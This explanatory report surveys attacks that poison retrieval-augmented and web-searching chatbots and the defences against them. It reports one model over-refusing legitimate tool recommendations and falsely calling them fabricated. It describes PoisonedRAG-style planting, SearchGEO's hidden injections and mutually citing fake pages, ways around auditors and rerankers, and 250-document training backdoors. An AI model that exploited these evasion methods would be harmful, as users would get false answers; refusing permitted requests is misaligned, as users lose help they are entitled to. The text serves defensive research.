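Zou and colleagues also tested the same questions on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The attack still succeeded for 94 to 100 percent of the questions, which supports the earlier point about size. Among 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the retriever fetched a planted text for 0.3 percent, and none of the answers changed. Random testing would therefore probably miss such an attack, as in the example of the thousand banks.

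These rates describe an unusually bad situation for the model, though. The system retrieved five passages and there were five planted texts, so between 89 and 100 percent of what the model read was false, and it had almost nothing true to compare with. When the system retrieved fifty passages instead, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41 percent, which is still high given that the planted texts made up only a tenth of what the model read. The models in the study, including PaLM 2 and GPT-4, also date from 2023 or earlier, and the strongest current models are several generations ahead.

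### More honest documents, fewer planted ones

Having many correct passages about the same thing protects a collection, even if size doesn't. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard question sets, and then on enlarged versions with extra passages that give the right answer. Seven of the attacks try to make the system give a chosen false answer. The other six try to make it refuse to answer, three of them only when a question contains a certain phrase. From the first group, the table shows PoisonedRAG and a version of CorruptRAG, a later attack designed to need only one planted text.

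| Attack and question set | Original collection | Some correct passages added | Many added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG, MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG, HotpotQA | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| CorruptRAG, MS-MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |

PoisonedRAG's starting success rate is lower here than in the original study. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge each answer, while Zou and colleagues counted the attack as successful whenever the answer contained the false one.

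An attacker can avoid this protection by choosing a question that few pages answer. Thousands of pages name the chief executive of OpenAI, but the number for a small bank's fraud line may appear on only one. A model is also least likely to have memorised facts like this, so the questions that most need retrieval are probably also the easiest to attack.

The number of texts an attacker needs has also fallen. In *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), one planted document per question succeeded in 61 to 91 percent of cases, though the conditions were easy for the attacker. The answering models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the collection for Natural Questions held about 120 honest passages for 100 questions, so each planted document had roughly one competitor. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) reports a fairer test, which used full-sized collections and the 8-billion-parameter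 Llama 3. When one of the five texts the model read was planted, a judge found that the model endorsed the false answer for 35 of 100 questions from HotpotQA and 42 of 100 from Natural Questions.

Results conflict on whether better models resist poisoning. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted five texts per question in a test where the system read ten passages. The attack succeeded 77 to 87 percent of the time against Llama 2, from 2023, and 23 to 40 percent of the time against GPT-4o, from 2024. But in *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found GPT-4o the most vulnerable of three models. It endorsed the false claim for 38 percent of the Natural Questions, compared with 4 and 6 percent for the other two. Dahal and Xiong found almost no difference between Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

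Yu and colleagues blame GPT-4o's stronger instruction-following. That is plausible, because a developer who uses retrieval wants a model that sticks to its sources, and such a model will also stick to false ones. Jiao and colleagues report results for the newest models they tested, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, only with a defence switched on, so it is unknown how well those models resist the attack without one. These studies also don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

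### Is the collection really weaker than the model?

So far the argument has assumed that planting a document is easier than corrupting the model itself by poisoning its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, rather than a fixed share of the training data as researchers used to think. For a large model, even a share of 0.1 percent would be an enormous amount of text. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

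The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to teach the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish. One hundred documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data.

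This makes the model look much easier to corrupt than before, but the two attacks still differ in access, delay and precision.

Both attackers need a similar kind of access, because both can publish on the open web. An attacker who targets a document collection needs one to five texts, while one who targets training data needs 250, all of which must enter that data. Souly and colleagues inserted the 250 themselves, so their result doesn't show how many an outsider would have to publish for enough to survive a developer's filters.

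A planted document takes effect as soon as the system indexes it, while a poisoned training document takes effect only after a developer trains and releases a new model, and its influence may fade before release. When the team trained a different model to switch from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean text gradually weakened the behavior.

The two attacks differ most in precision. Gibberish after a trigger phrase is a nuisance, and an ordinary customer would never type the phrase. The team also poisoned a later stage of training to create a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. But none of the experiments made a model give a chosen false answer to an ordinary question, as PoisonedRAG does. We shouldn't assume that 250 poisoned documents would be enough to change one phone number in a model's memory.

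Training attacks also have advantages for an attacker. An operator who finds a planted document can delete it, but a backdoor stays in the model until someone trains it out, and every product built on that model inherits it. Retrieval doesn't remove this risk, because a chatbot that answers from documents still runs on a model trained on the open web. Its users are therefore exposed to both attacks.

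The premise therefore holds for collections that take in text from strangers, such as wiki pages, forum posts and customers' messages. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. The premise fails for a handbook that only three employees can edit. An outsider would have to steal an account or recruit one of the three to poison it, and the model behind the chatbot may then be easier to attack.

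The attack studies also don't measure how many ordinary errors retrieval removes. They measure the harm it can do by comparing a clean collection with a poisoned one, but they don't compare a model that has retrieval with one that doesn't.

### Filters and majority votes

Simple filters don't stop the attack. Zou and colleagues removed exact duplicates, which changed nothing because the planted texts all differed. They also looked for unnatural prose, but a language model had written most of the planted text, and it read about as smoothly as the legitimate passages.

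A reranker does better, although developers add it for quality, not security. This slower model reads the question together with each of the top hundred or so candidates and passes on the best five. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained one on ordinary questions and documents, with no examples of attacks. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 73 to 35 percent and that of one version of CorruptRAG from 86 to 3 percent. Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, from 33 to 37 percent, so the reranker improved both grounding and security in this test. But much of its protection depended on attackers not expecting it. When the same researchers designed an attack to get past the reranker, the success rate rose back to 72 percent, or 59 percent with a single planted text.

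GuardRAG, the defence that Jiao and colleagues built, is designed to detect groups of planted documents. It fetches ten documents instead of five, drops near-copies and groups the rest by similarity. It then removes the most suspicious group of three or more, judged by the group's size, how similar its documents are to each other, and how close they are to the question. With five planted texts per question, GuardRAG cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 23–40 percent to 0–8 percent. An attacker who knew the defence and made the planted texts less similar to each other still fooled Llama 2 in 23 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent without the defence. The filter isn't built to catch a single planted document, because one document doesn't form a group.

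GuardRAG can also mistake accurate documents that say the same thing in different words for a coordinated attack. With the filter on, accuracy was 90 percent on an ordinary clean collection, but 72 percent when Jiao and colleagues filled a clean collection with paraphrases of the truth. The filter can therefore remove the agreement among many sources that protects an unfiltered system.

Consensus methods do the opposite and rely on the majority. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how placing each document after the question shifts the internal state of a separate model. It subtracts what all the shifts have in common, finds the point with the smallest total distance to the rest (the geometric median), and discards the documents whose shifts lie far from it. The geometric median stays near the honest documents as long as they outnumber the planted ones.

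Quan and colleagues prove that the method leaves no planted texts in its final set of documents if certain conditions hold. Fewer than half of the k documents the system fetches may be planted. The genuine documents must cluster together, and the planted ones must lie apart from them in the separate model's internal state. With k = 5, the proof covers at most two planted texts, but the original PoisonedRAG attack used five. The operator can't check the other conditions beforehand because he doesn't know which documents are planted. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't protect against genuine documents that are out of date. If a bank changes the number of its fraud line and nine pages with the old number outweigh the one with the new number, the customer gets the disconnected number.

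RobustRAG, an earlier certified method by Xiang and colleagues, has the model answer from each passage or small group separately and then combines the answers, so one planted passage can spoil only one answer. In tests by Yu and colleagues with one planted text per question, it cut the attacks' average success rate from 27.5 to 14.3 percent. It did little against five planted texts. Yang and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate of their own attack from 72 to 69 percent, while the time to answer 100 questions rose from 3.4 to 25.3 minutes.

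### Defences that add wrong answers

A defence that changes how a system answers can also break answers that were fine. Dahal and Xiong tested for this by generating four answers to every question, using clean and poisoned documents with the defence off and on. With poisoned documents, let P be the share of questions where the defence removed the attacker's answer, and J the share where that answer appeared only with the defence on. The net benefit is P − J, but an evaluation that counts only blocked attacks measures only P.

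One of the defences, TrustRAG, filters out suspicious documents and has the model compare the rest with what it learned in training, so the system again relies partly on the model. With one planted text per question on HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 responses and introduced it into 20 others.

That result is partly an artefact of the scoring program, which counted every response that contained the false answer, even if the response rejected it. When the researchers checked all 40 by hand, they confirmed 16 of the removals and only 6 of the introductions. A language model used to identify responses that endorsed the false answer counted 35 without TrustRAG and 11 with it on the same 100 questions. TrustRAG therefore helped considerably, but it also caused several wrong answers that a count of blocked attacks would leave out. It is unclear whether it makes answers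 worse when there is no attack, because the model couldn't determine whether most of those answers were correct.

A plain instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence did worse, raising endorsement of the false answer from 35 to 61 percent on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 percent on Natural Questions. Jiao and colleagues found a similar effect with InstructRAG, a method in which the model reasons explicitly about which passages to trust. With five planted texts, GPT-4o's rate rose from 23–40 percent to 78–87 percent. Reasoning about sources apparently gives a model another opportunity to accept the false answer, at least when half the sources support it.

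Dahal and Xiong also tried detectors that raise an alarm when the retrieval scores look odd. With one planted text on HotpotQA, the best two caught 59 of the 60 responses containing the false answer. With five planted texts, they caught none of 96. The likely reason is that planted texts then filled nearly all the places, so there were no honest scores for them to differ from. A buyer who saw only the first figure would think the problem solved. (The study used adapted versions of several published defences, so its numbers don't settle how well the originals perform.)

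### Keeping the documents away from the model that answers

If a model can't reliably ignore what it reads, a designer can keep it from reading the documents. This is information-flow control, a computer security technique that restricts where untrusted data can go. In Yu and colleagues' system, Cordon-MAS, one model reads the retrieved documents and reduces them to short structured claims. An auditor compares the claims with each other, a gate checks whether enough claims survive to answer the question, and a final model writes the answer using only those claims.

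With one planted text per question, average attack success over five question sets fell from 27.5 to 2.1 percent. Prompting a single model to look for contradictions lowered the rate only from 34 to 24 percent on two of those sets, even though the model often detected the contradictions.

The tradeoff is that Cordon-MAS refuses to answer 40 percent of questions when nobody is attacking. It was right on about 49 percent of all questions and wrong on about 11 percent, while the undefended system answered everything and was right on 53 percent and wrong on 47 percent. Replacing most of the wrong answers with refusals is a good trade for a customer about to read out her card details, but it may not be for someone looking up a film's cast.

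The auditor's rule shows why the system refuses so often and how to get past it. It gives each claim a risk R = I × (1 − S), where I measures how much the answer would change without the claim and S is the share of related claims in other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim with R above 0.65. Suppose a planted page gives a false number for a bank's fraud line, with I = 0.9, and no other page agrees. Then R is 0.9, and the auditor rejects the number. It also rejects the bank's real number, with the same R, if that number appears only on the bank's own page. If the fraudster plants enough pages to raise S to 0.5, R falls to 0.45 and the auditor accepts the false number. In the experiments, planted documents that supported each other passed the audit 70 percent of the time.

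## Chatbots that search the live web

A chatbot that searches the web answers from a collection that no single operator controls. The model writes a query, and a search engine returns perhaps ten results, each with a title, an address and a short summary called a snippet. The model reads some of the pages, searches again if it needs to, and writes its answer. The user relies on the search engine's ranking and on whoever wrote the pages near the top. An attacker doesn't need the write access he would need to change a company's handbook, but he does have to get his page into the results.

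### How many errors searching removes

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without web search. The test used 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. One asks whether a court may hear testimony that a mechanic talked of visiting his mother 1,000 miles away the night before he allegedly assaulted a nurse. A second model played the user and asked follow-up questions, and the tested model was instructed to cite sources for its factual claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60 percent without search and about 30 percent with it, the latter being the lowest in the study. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a rate of 38.2 percent, according to The Decoder.

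The rates are so high partly because of how hallucinations were defined. Except in programming, a judging program looked up each cited source and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't contain what the model attributed to it. Some of those claims may be true but unsupported. A model without search also has to cite sources from memory, so part of the improvement with search comes from more accurate citations rather than better knowledge. When judging what a source contained, the program agreed with the consensus of two human readers 88 percent of the time, while the readers agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time.

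Search has less room to reduce errors when questions are easier. In 2025 OpenAI measured the hallucination rates of GPT-5's reasoning version on three standard sets of requests for long factual answers. Turning search on lowered the rates from 1.1, 1.4 and 3.7 percent to 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 percent. Fan and colleagues note that such tests mostly use topics the web covers extensively.

Google's FACTS benchmark has one set of questions for models answering from memory and another for models that can search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 76 percent of questions correctly from memory and 84 percent with search, GPT-5 56 and 78 percent, and Claude 4.5 Opus 31 and 73 percent. Because the questions differ, subtracting one score from the other doesn't isolate the effect of search, but search probably explains much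 of a gap as wide as Claude's.

Search seems to help most with facts that a model doesn't know well. Those facts are often the easiest to fake, as with the small bank's fraud line.

### One page about hot dogs

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain put a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and named himself the champion. He says in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that it took 20 minutes. Within a day, Google's AI products and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. Germain needed only one page, compared with the five texts per question that the attacker planted in PoisonedRAG.

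He had picked an easy target. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's record of searches for the topic is a flat line. The topic was what researchers call a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. When only one page covers such a subject, it comes first in the search results however poor it is, and nothing on other pages or in the model's training data contradicts it.

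Some voids are temporary. If a false story about a battle appears in the morning and the first careful report appears in the evening, a chatbot can find only the false story until then. An attacker can also create a void by inventing a product or an organisation, because every page that mentions the name will be the attacker's own.

Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Search can also help users find information missing from English-language sources. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a chatbot had found the only refutation of a conspiracy theory, in a Turkish source, and summarised it for him in English.

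Germain's hoax is a single trial on a subject where nobody had a reason to correct him. It shows how little effort the attack can take, but estimating how often it succeeds requires testing many questions and several kinds of attack.

### SearchGEO's six attacks

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) presents such a test, called SearchGEO. The name comes from generative engine optimisation, which means writing web pages so that AI systems will include them in their answers. The researchers tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, all of which invite the model to recommend a product or service. Each model answered every question seven times, once with genuine Google results and once under each of six attacks, for a total of 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacked. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended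 the attacker's product.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already placed pages in the search results. They replaced either the first result or the first three of the ten with planted pages.

| What the model finds | Average success over 13 models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text with an instruction to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text with false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
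| A false snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three different-looking pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that agree and cite each other | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden instructions, a form of prompt injection, almost never worked. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to recognise and refuse commands in a web page. Faked evidence contains no command to refuse. The model is supposed to use evidence, and three sites that seem to agree look like good evidence. On Gemini 3 Flash, attacks using the same hiding places succeeded 2.3 percent of the time with instructions and 18.2 percent of the time with false facts.

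In a further experiment on Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 39 percent of the time when the researchers planted one page, 55 percent with two different-looking pages and 77 percent with three. Repeating the same page three times did not raise the success rate, and moving the planted pages down the list made no significant difference. Agreement among sources is a reason for belief only if the sources are independent, and an "institute" page, a "news" page and a "forum" page written by the same fraudster count as only one source.

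The attacks succeeded 13.4 percent of the time on average. Success rates ranged from 0.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Wherever Chen and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller model of the same generation from one company, attacks succeeded less often against the larger one. For example, the rate was 9 percent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and 20 percent for its V4 Flash. Users of a cheap or free version may therefore get less protection without knowing it.

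A user's risk is these rates multiplied by the chance that planted pages reach the search results. If a fraudster manages that for one question in a hundred, even Gemini 3 Flash recommends his product for about 0.3 percent of the questions he targets. In a data void, planted pages are almost certain to reach the results, so the full rate applies. Counting only outright recommendations also misses some influence. When three pages citing each other failed to get a recommendation, they still moved the answer noticeably toward the attacker's claim in 15 percent of cases.

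Instructions to be careful helped here, unlike in Dahal and Xiong's experiments. A prompt telling the model to examine and compare its sources cut the attacks' success rate from 31.4 to 24.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent for MiniMax M2.7. Running the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents, lowered the rate for two models and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's rate rose by 31.8 percentage points when the attack was a single page posing as an institution. The researchers don't know which part of OpenClaw caused these changes.

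GPT-5.4-mini judged all the answers, although it was also one of the models being tested. A Claude model gave the same verdicts on a sample, so the overlap probably matters little. The cached search results are a bigger limitation, because real search rankings change and honest companies compete for the same positions.

### A cautious model and a real product

A model that never recommends anything unfamiliar would score 0.0 percent on SearchGEO. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second, smaller test that also counted wrong refusals as errors. They asked two of the most resistant models to recommend a "skill", an add-on that lets an OpenClaw agent do a job such as running payroll. OpenClaw is a real product, and in the first round all the search results were genuine.

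Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions, and in eight it dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer every time. The researchers then planted three pages that gave matching accounts of an invented skill. Claude refused all ten requests, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill in all ten and printed the exact command to install it. Running that command on a real computer could have installed malware.

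The Claude model's error may be narrow. It made no false rejections on three questions about a rival agent program or eight about other developer tools. When the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the agent would only read data, the false accusations stopped, though the model still withheld a useful answer in three of the four. GPT-5.4-mini's error was broader. When the test included two other agent products, it accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

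GPT-5.4-mini had resisted more than 99 percent of attacks in the main test. It searched little there, 1.4 times per case on average, and Chen and colleagues infer that it relied on its training data. That would protect it on questions about established medicines or banks, but not about products too new to appear in that data. This result fits well with Shkolnikov's warning that a model can pass a test of resistance by ignoring its sources. A company choosing a model from the main table would not have seen the problem.

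### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots with false claims that are already circulating, whereas SearchGEO's falsehoods are artificial. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims and put each to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a "malign" request from someone who wants to produce misinformation. They then record whether the chatbot debunked the claim, gave no real answer, or repeated it.

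*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) compares chatbots in August 2024, when many still declined to discuss recent events, with chatbots in August 2025, when live search had become standard. The table adds three other audits. The debunking rates for both Augusts and for June 2025 are 100% minus the other two rates.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Debunked |
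|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | more than 28% | – | – |

NewsGuard's headline finding is that the share of false answers nearly doubled, from 18 to 35 percent. But correct debunkings also rose between the two Augusts, from 51 to 65 percent, because the chatbots stopped refusing to answer. Of the 31 percentage points that had been refusals, 17 became false answers and 14 became correct debunkings. Among answered questions, the false share rose from 26 to 35 percent, a real but much smaller deterioration. Users who would have responded to a refusal by reading a newspaper are worse off, but those who would have believed the rumour anyway now have a better than even chance of being corrected.

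Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) mentions that companies gave chatbots access to the web during that year and had them decline fewer prompts. NewsGuard didn't test the same chatbot with search on and off, so its audits can't separate the effects of these two changes. Perplexity's results are evidence against blaming search alone. Its product had searched the web from the start, yet it debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated 46.67 percent of them a year later, according to The Decoder. Claude had the lowest rate in August 2025, at 10 percent, and ChatGPT repeated 40 percent. Each chatbot received 30 prompts, so these rates correspond to 14, 3 and 12 answers.

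The choice of claims also strongly affects the results. One month after the June figures in Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) recorded a fall in the combined rate of false answers and non-answers from 40 to 25 percent. In August the share of false answers rose by 15 points. Chatbots don't change that much in a month. Had NewsGuard compared August 2024 with July 2025, it would have found false answers almost level, at 18 and 20 percent, and debunkings up by half. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) puts 11 chatbots at more than 28 percent, which is within the previous summer's range and so doesn't support a claim that chatbots are still getting worse.

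A third of the prompts ask for misinformation, and a chatbot that complies has misbehaved without deceiving its user. NewsGuard also counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats the false claim with only a caveat. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because some people do come to chatbots with an agenda. That is a fair reason to include them, but the resulting average is a poor measure of how often an ordinary user reads something false. Wording also matters in other tests. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots on emerging news, which found "acute fragility under imperfect prompts" and large differences between regions.

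None of these audits compares chatbots with the search engines people used before them. NPR and NewsGuard made that comparison in July 2026. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, and put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots corrected the premise, and overall they debunked about three quarters of the stories.

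A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though this test favors search engines, which could pass with one accurate link whether or not a user would click on it. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the plain links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories for which they appeared. Grounding in search results therefore helped the chatbots but hurt the summaries. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, which is true, but that limits the significance of the good results as well as the bad ones.

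NPR also found that Claude's failed answers drew on state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. A Claude model's SearchGEO score of 0.0 percent evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of false page.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) presents NewsGuard's case that the network is deliberately poisoning chatbots. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, far more than an effort to persuade its human readers would explain, and NewsGuard says they spread just 207 false claims. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda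 in Moscow, had told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Deliberately poisoning chatbots in this way is known as LLM (large language model) grooming.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disagree with NewsGuard. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), they say they think chatbots cite Pravda sites because no reliable source has covered the subject. Each side ran its own test in spring 2025, and NewsGuard's figures are in infoDOCKET (2025).

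| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each worded in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Debunked it | 48.22% | – |
| Gave no answer | 18.22% | – |
| Cited the network | 7 of the 10 chatbots | 8% of responses |

The results of 33.55 and 5 percent contradict each other less than they seem to, because the two tests measured very different things. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions, while two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malign. Three of the 13 questions Alyukov and colleagues asked concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither its full list of prompts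 nor its scoring rules, which makes it impossible to tell how much each difference matters. Their sample is smaller than it sounds, since they got 416 responses by asking the same 13 questions 32 times, in two countries and with four copies of each chatbot.

Their main evidence is which questions produced the citations. Of the 34 responses that cited a Pravda site, 14 answered questions taken from NewsGuard and 20 answered narrow questions that the researchers had modelled on Pravda's own stories, such as one on 13 supposed Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if grooming had worked, citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions. Only four of the 34 responses used the site to support a false claim. A third of the other 30 presented it as one side in a set of "conflicting reports", which is still harmful.

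But this evidence doesn't rule out deliberate seeding, since someone may have planted the false page that a data void lets rise to the top of the results. Anyone who floods the web with falsehoods will succeed first where there is no competition, as Germain did, so both explanations predict citations on obscure subjects. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates everything in bulk, whereas a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on niche topics, though they concede that they can't entirely dismiss a targeted campaign. NewsGuard has moved toward their view. Its August 2025 report, as quoted by Euronews (2025), describes chatbots "stumbling into data voids where only the malign actors offer information".

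The timing also suggests that the network was not the only cause of the false answers. In June 2024 NewsGuard put 570 prompts about Russian false claims to ten chatbots. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, 152 responses contained the claim, another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, and 144 were refusals. The chatbots therefore repeated false claims in 32 percent of responses, almost the same share as in March 2025, though the claims were different. NewsGuard tested chatbots on Pravda's claims again in May 2025. According to its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the combined rate of false answers and non-answers was 24 percent, down from 52 percent in March. NewsGuard had publicised the network between those two tests, so companies may have blocked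 its sites, and the chatbots may have found new articles debunking its claims.

Newer evidence concerns training data rather than live search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training text, contains material from the Pravda network and the Russian broadcaster RT. Researchers could sometimes prompt a major open-weight (freely downloadable) model to reproduce propaganda from the archive nearly word for word. This establishes that the material enters training data, but not that anyone put it there to influence AI or that it changes the answers to ordinary questions.

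The two explanations call for different remedies. If the network is the problem, search engines and developers can easily block its 150 or so domains, although the owners can register new ones. If the problem is missing coverage, other unreliable sites can still fill the void after those domains are blocked. Alyukov and colleagues recommend supporting journalism on neglected subjects and having search engines pass warnings about data voids on to chatbots. These warnings could protect users on the first day of a false story because they don't require anyone to have refuted it yet.

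## Citations in Google's AI Overviews and in legal research tools

Most chatbots that search the web link their claims to pages, so a reader can check an answer for herself. The link can let her down even when nobody has planted a false page. Suppose a chatbot gives a number for a bank's fraud line and cites a web page for it. That citation can fail in four ways:

| How the citation fails | What the reader finds | What it takes to notice |
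|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | An error page | Opening the link, which takes seconds |
| The source exists but doesn't support the claim | A page with a different number, or none | Reading the source, which takes a minute for a contact page and perhaps an hour for a court opinion |
| The source supports the claim, but the model didn't take the claim from it | The number the chatbot gave | An experiment, such as changing the page and asking again, which an ordinary reader can't do |
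| The source supports the claim and is itself wrong | The number the chatbot gave, which the bank no longer uses | A second source that doesn't depend on the first |

Checking a citation can backfire when the source itself is wrong. If the cited page lists an outdated phone number, a reader who checks the page will see the number confirmed and dial it with more confidence.

Where the model got a number matters even if the page confirms it. If the model remembered the number from training and the chatbot then looked for a page that contained it, the chatbot may go on giving the old number after the bank changes it and updates its page. The chatbot would then lose a main advantage of retrieval.

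Some early AI search tools often cited sources that didn't exist. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools got more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries wrong, and 154 of the 200 citations from Grok 3 led to error pages. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the article among the first three results, so ordinary search was clearly better at this task. However, few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, and all eight tools have changed since.

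### What AI Overviews cite

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. A Gemini model writes them from web pages and adds links. Before AI Overviews, people relied on Google to rank pages, then chose one and read it. Someone who reads only the overview also relies on Gemini to choose the pages and report correctly what they say.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7 percent of all searches, but for 64.7 percent of those worded as questions. The researchers failed to get text from less than 1 percent of the cited pages they tried to collect, so dead links seem to be rare.

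They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 separate factual claims and to compare each claim with the pages that its overview cited. The pages supported 89.0 percent of the claims. The other 11.0 percent were unsupported:

- For 7.0 percent, no cited page addressed the claim. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site called AXS, while the cited pages named only other sellers.
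- For 4.1 percent, a cited page contradicted the claim, or the cited pages disagreed with each other. One overview had the Artemis II spacecraft orbiting the Moon, but a cited page explained that it would only loop around it.

Claims that no page addressed may still be true, so 11.0 percent is not an error rate. It is probably also too high as a measure of missing support. Xu and colleagues didn't collect pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms, although overviews often cite them. If those pages had supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3 percent. Pages cited for weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the researchers read them.

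Unsupported claims were also spread across many overviews. The median overview had support for 93 percent of its claims, but only 42 percent of overviews had support for all their claims.

The cited sites were more credible on average than the first page of ordinary results. They scored 0.73 on a published index that runs from 0 to 1 and combines ratings by experts and the public, compared with 0.61 for the first-page links. Part of the difference comes from social media and other sites without strong editorial control, which supplied half of the first-page links but only 14 percent of the citations. However, the top result scored 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the citations on the same searches, and the top five results scored almost the same as the citations. Someone who used to read only the first result or two has therefore not gained better sources.

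Xu and colleagues also conclude that source quality and support are largely unrelated. If so, citing better sites won't by itself reduce unsupported claims. But they don't give a correlation figure, and their breakdown by topic suggests the two are somewhat related. In the five topics with the best-supported claims, including health and science, the cited sites had above-average credibility. Shopping, technology, and jobs and education were among the worst-supported topics, and their cited sites had below-average credibility. Fast-changing pages explain part of the low support in those three topics, so it remains unclear whether source quality affects support.

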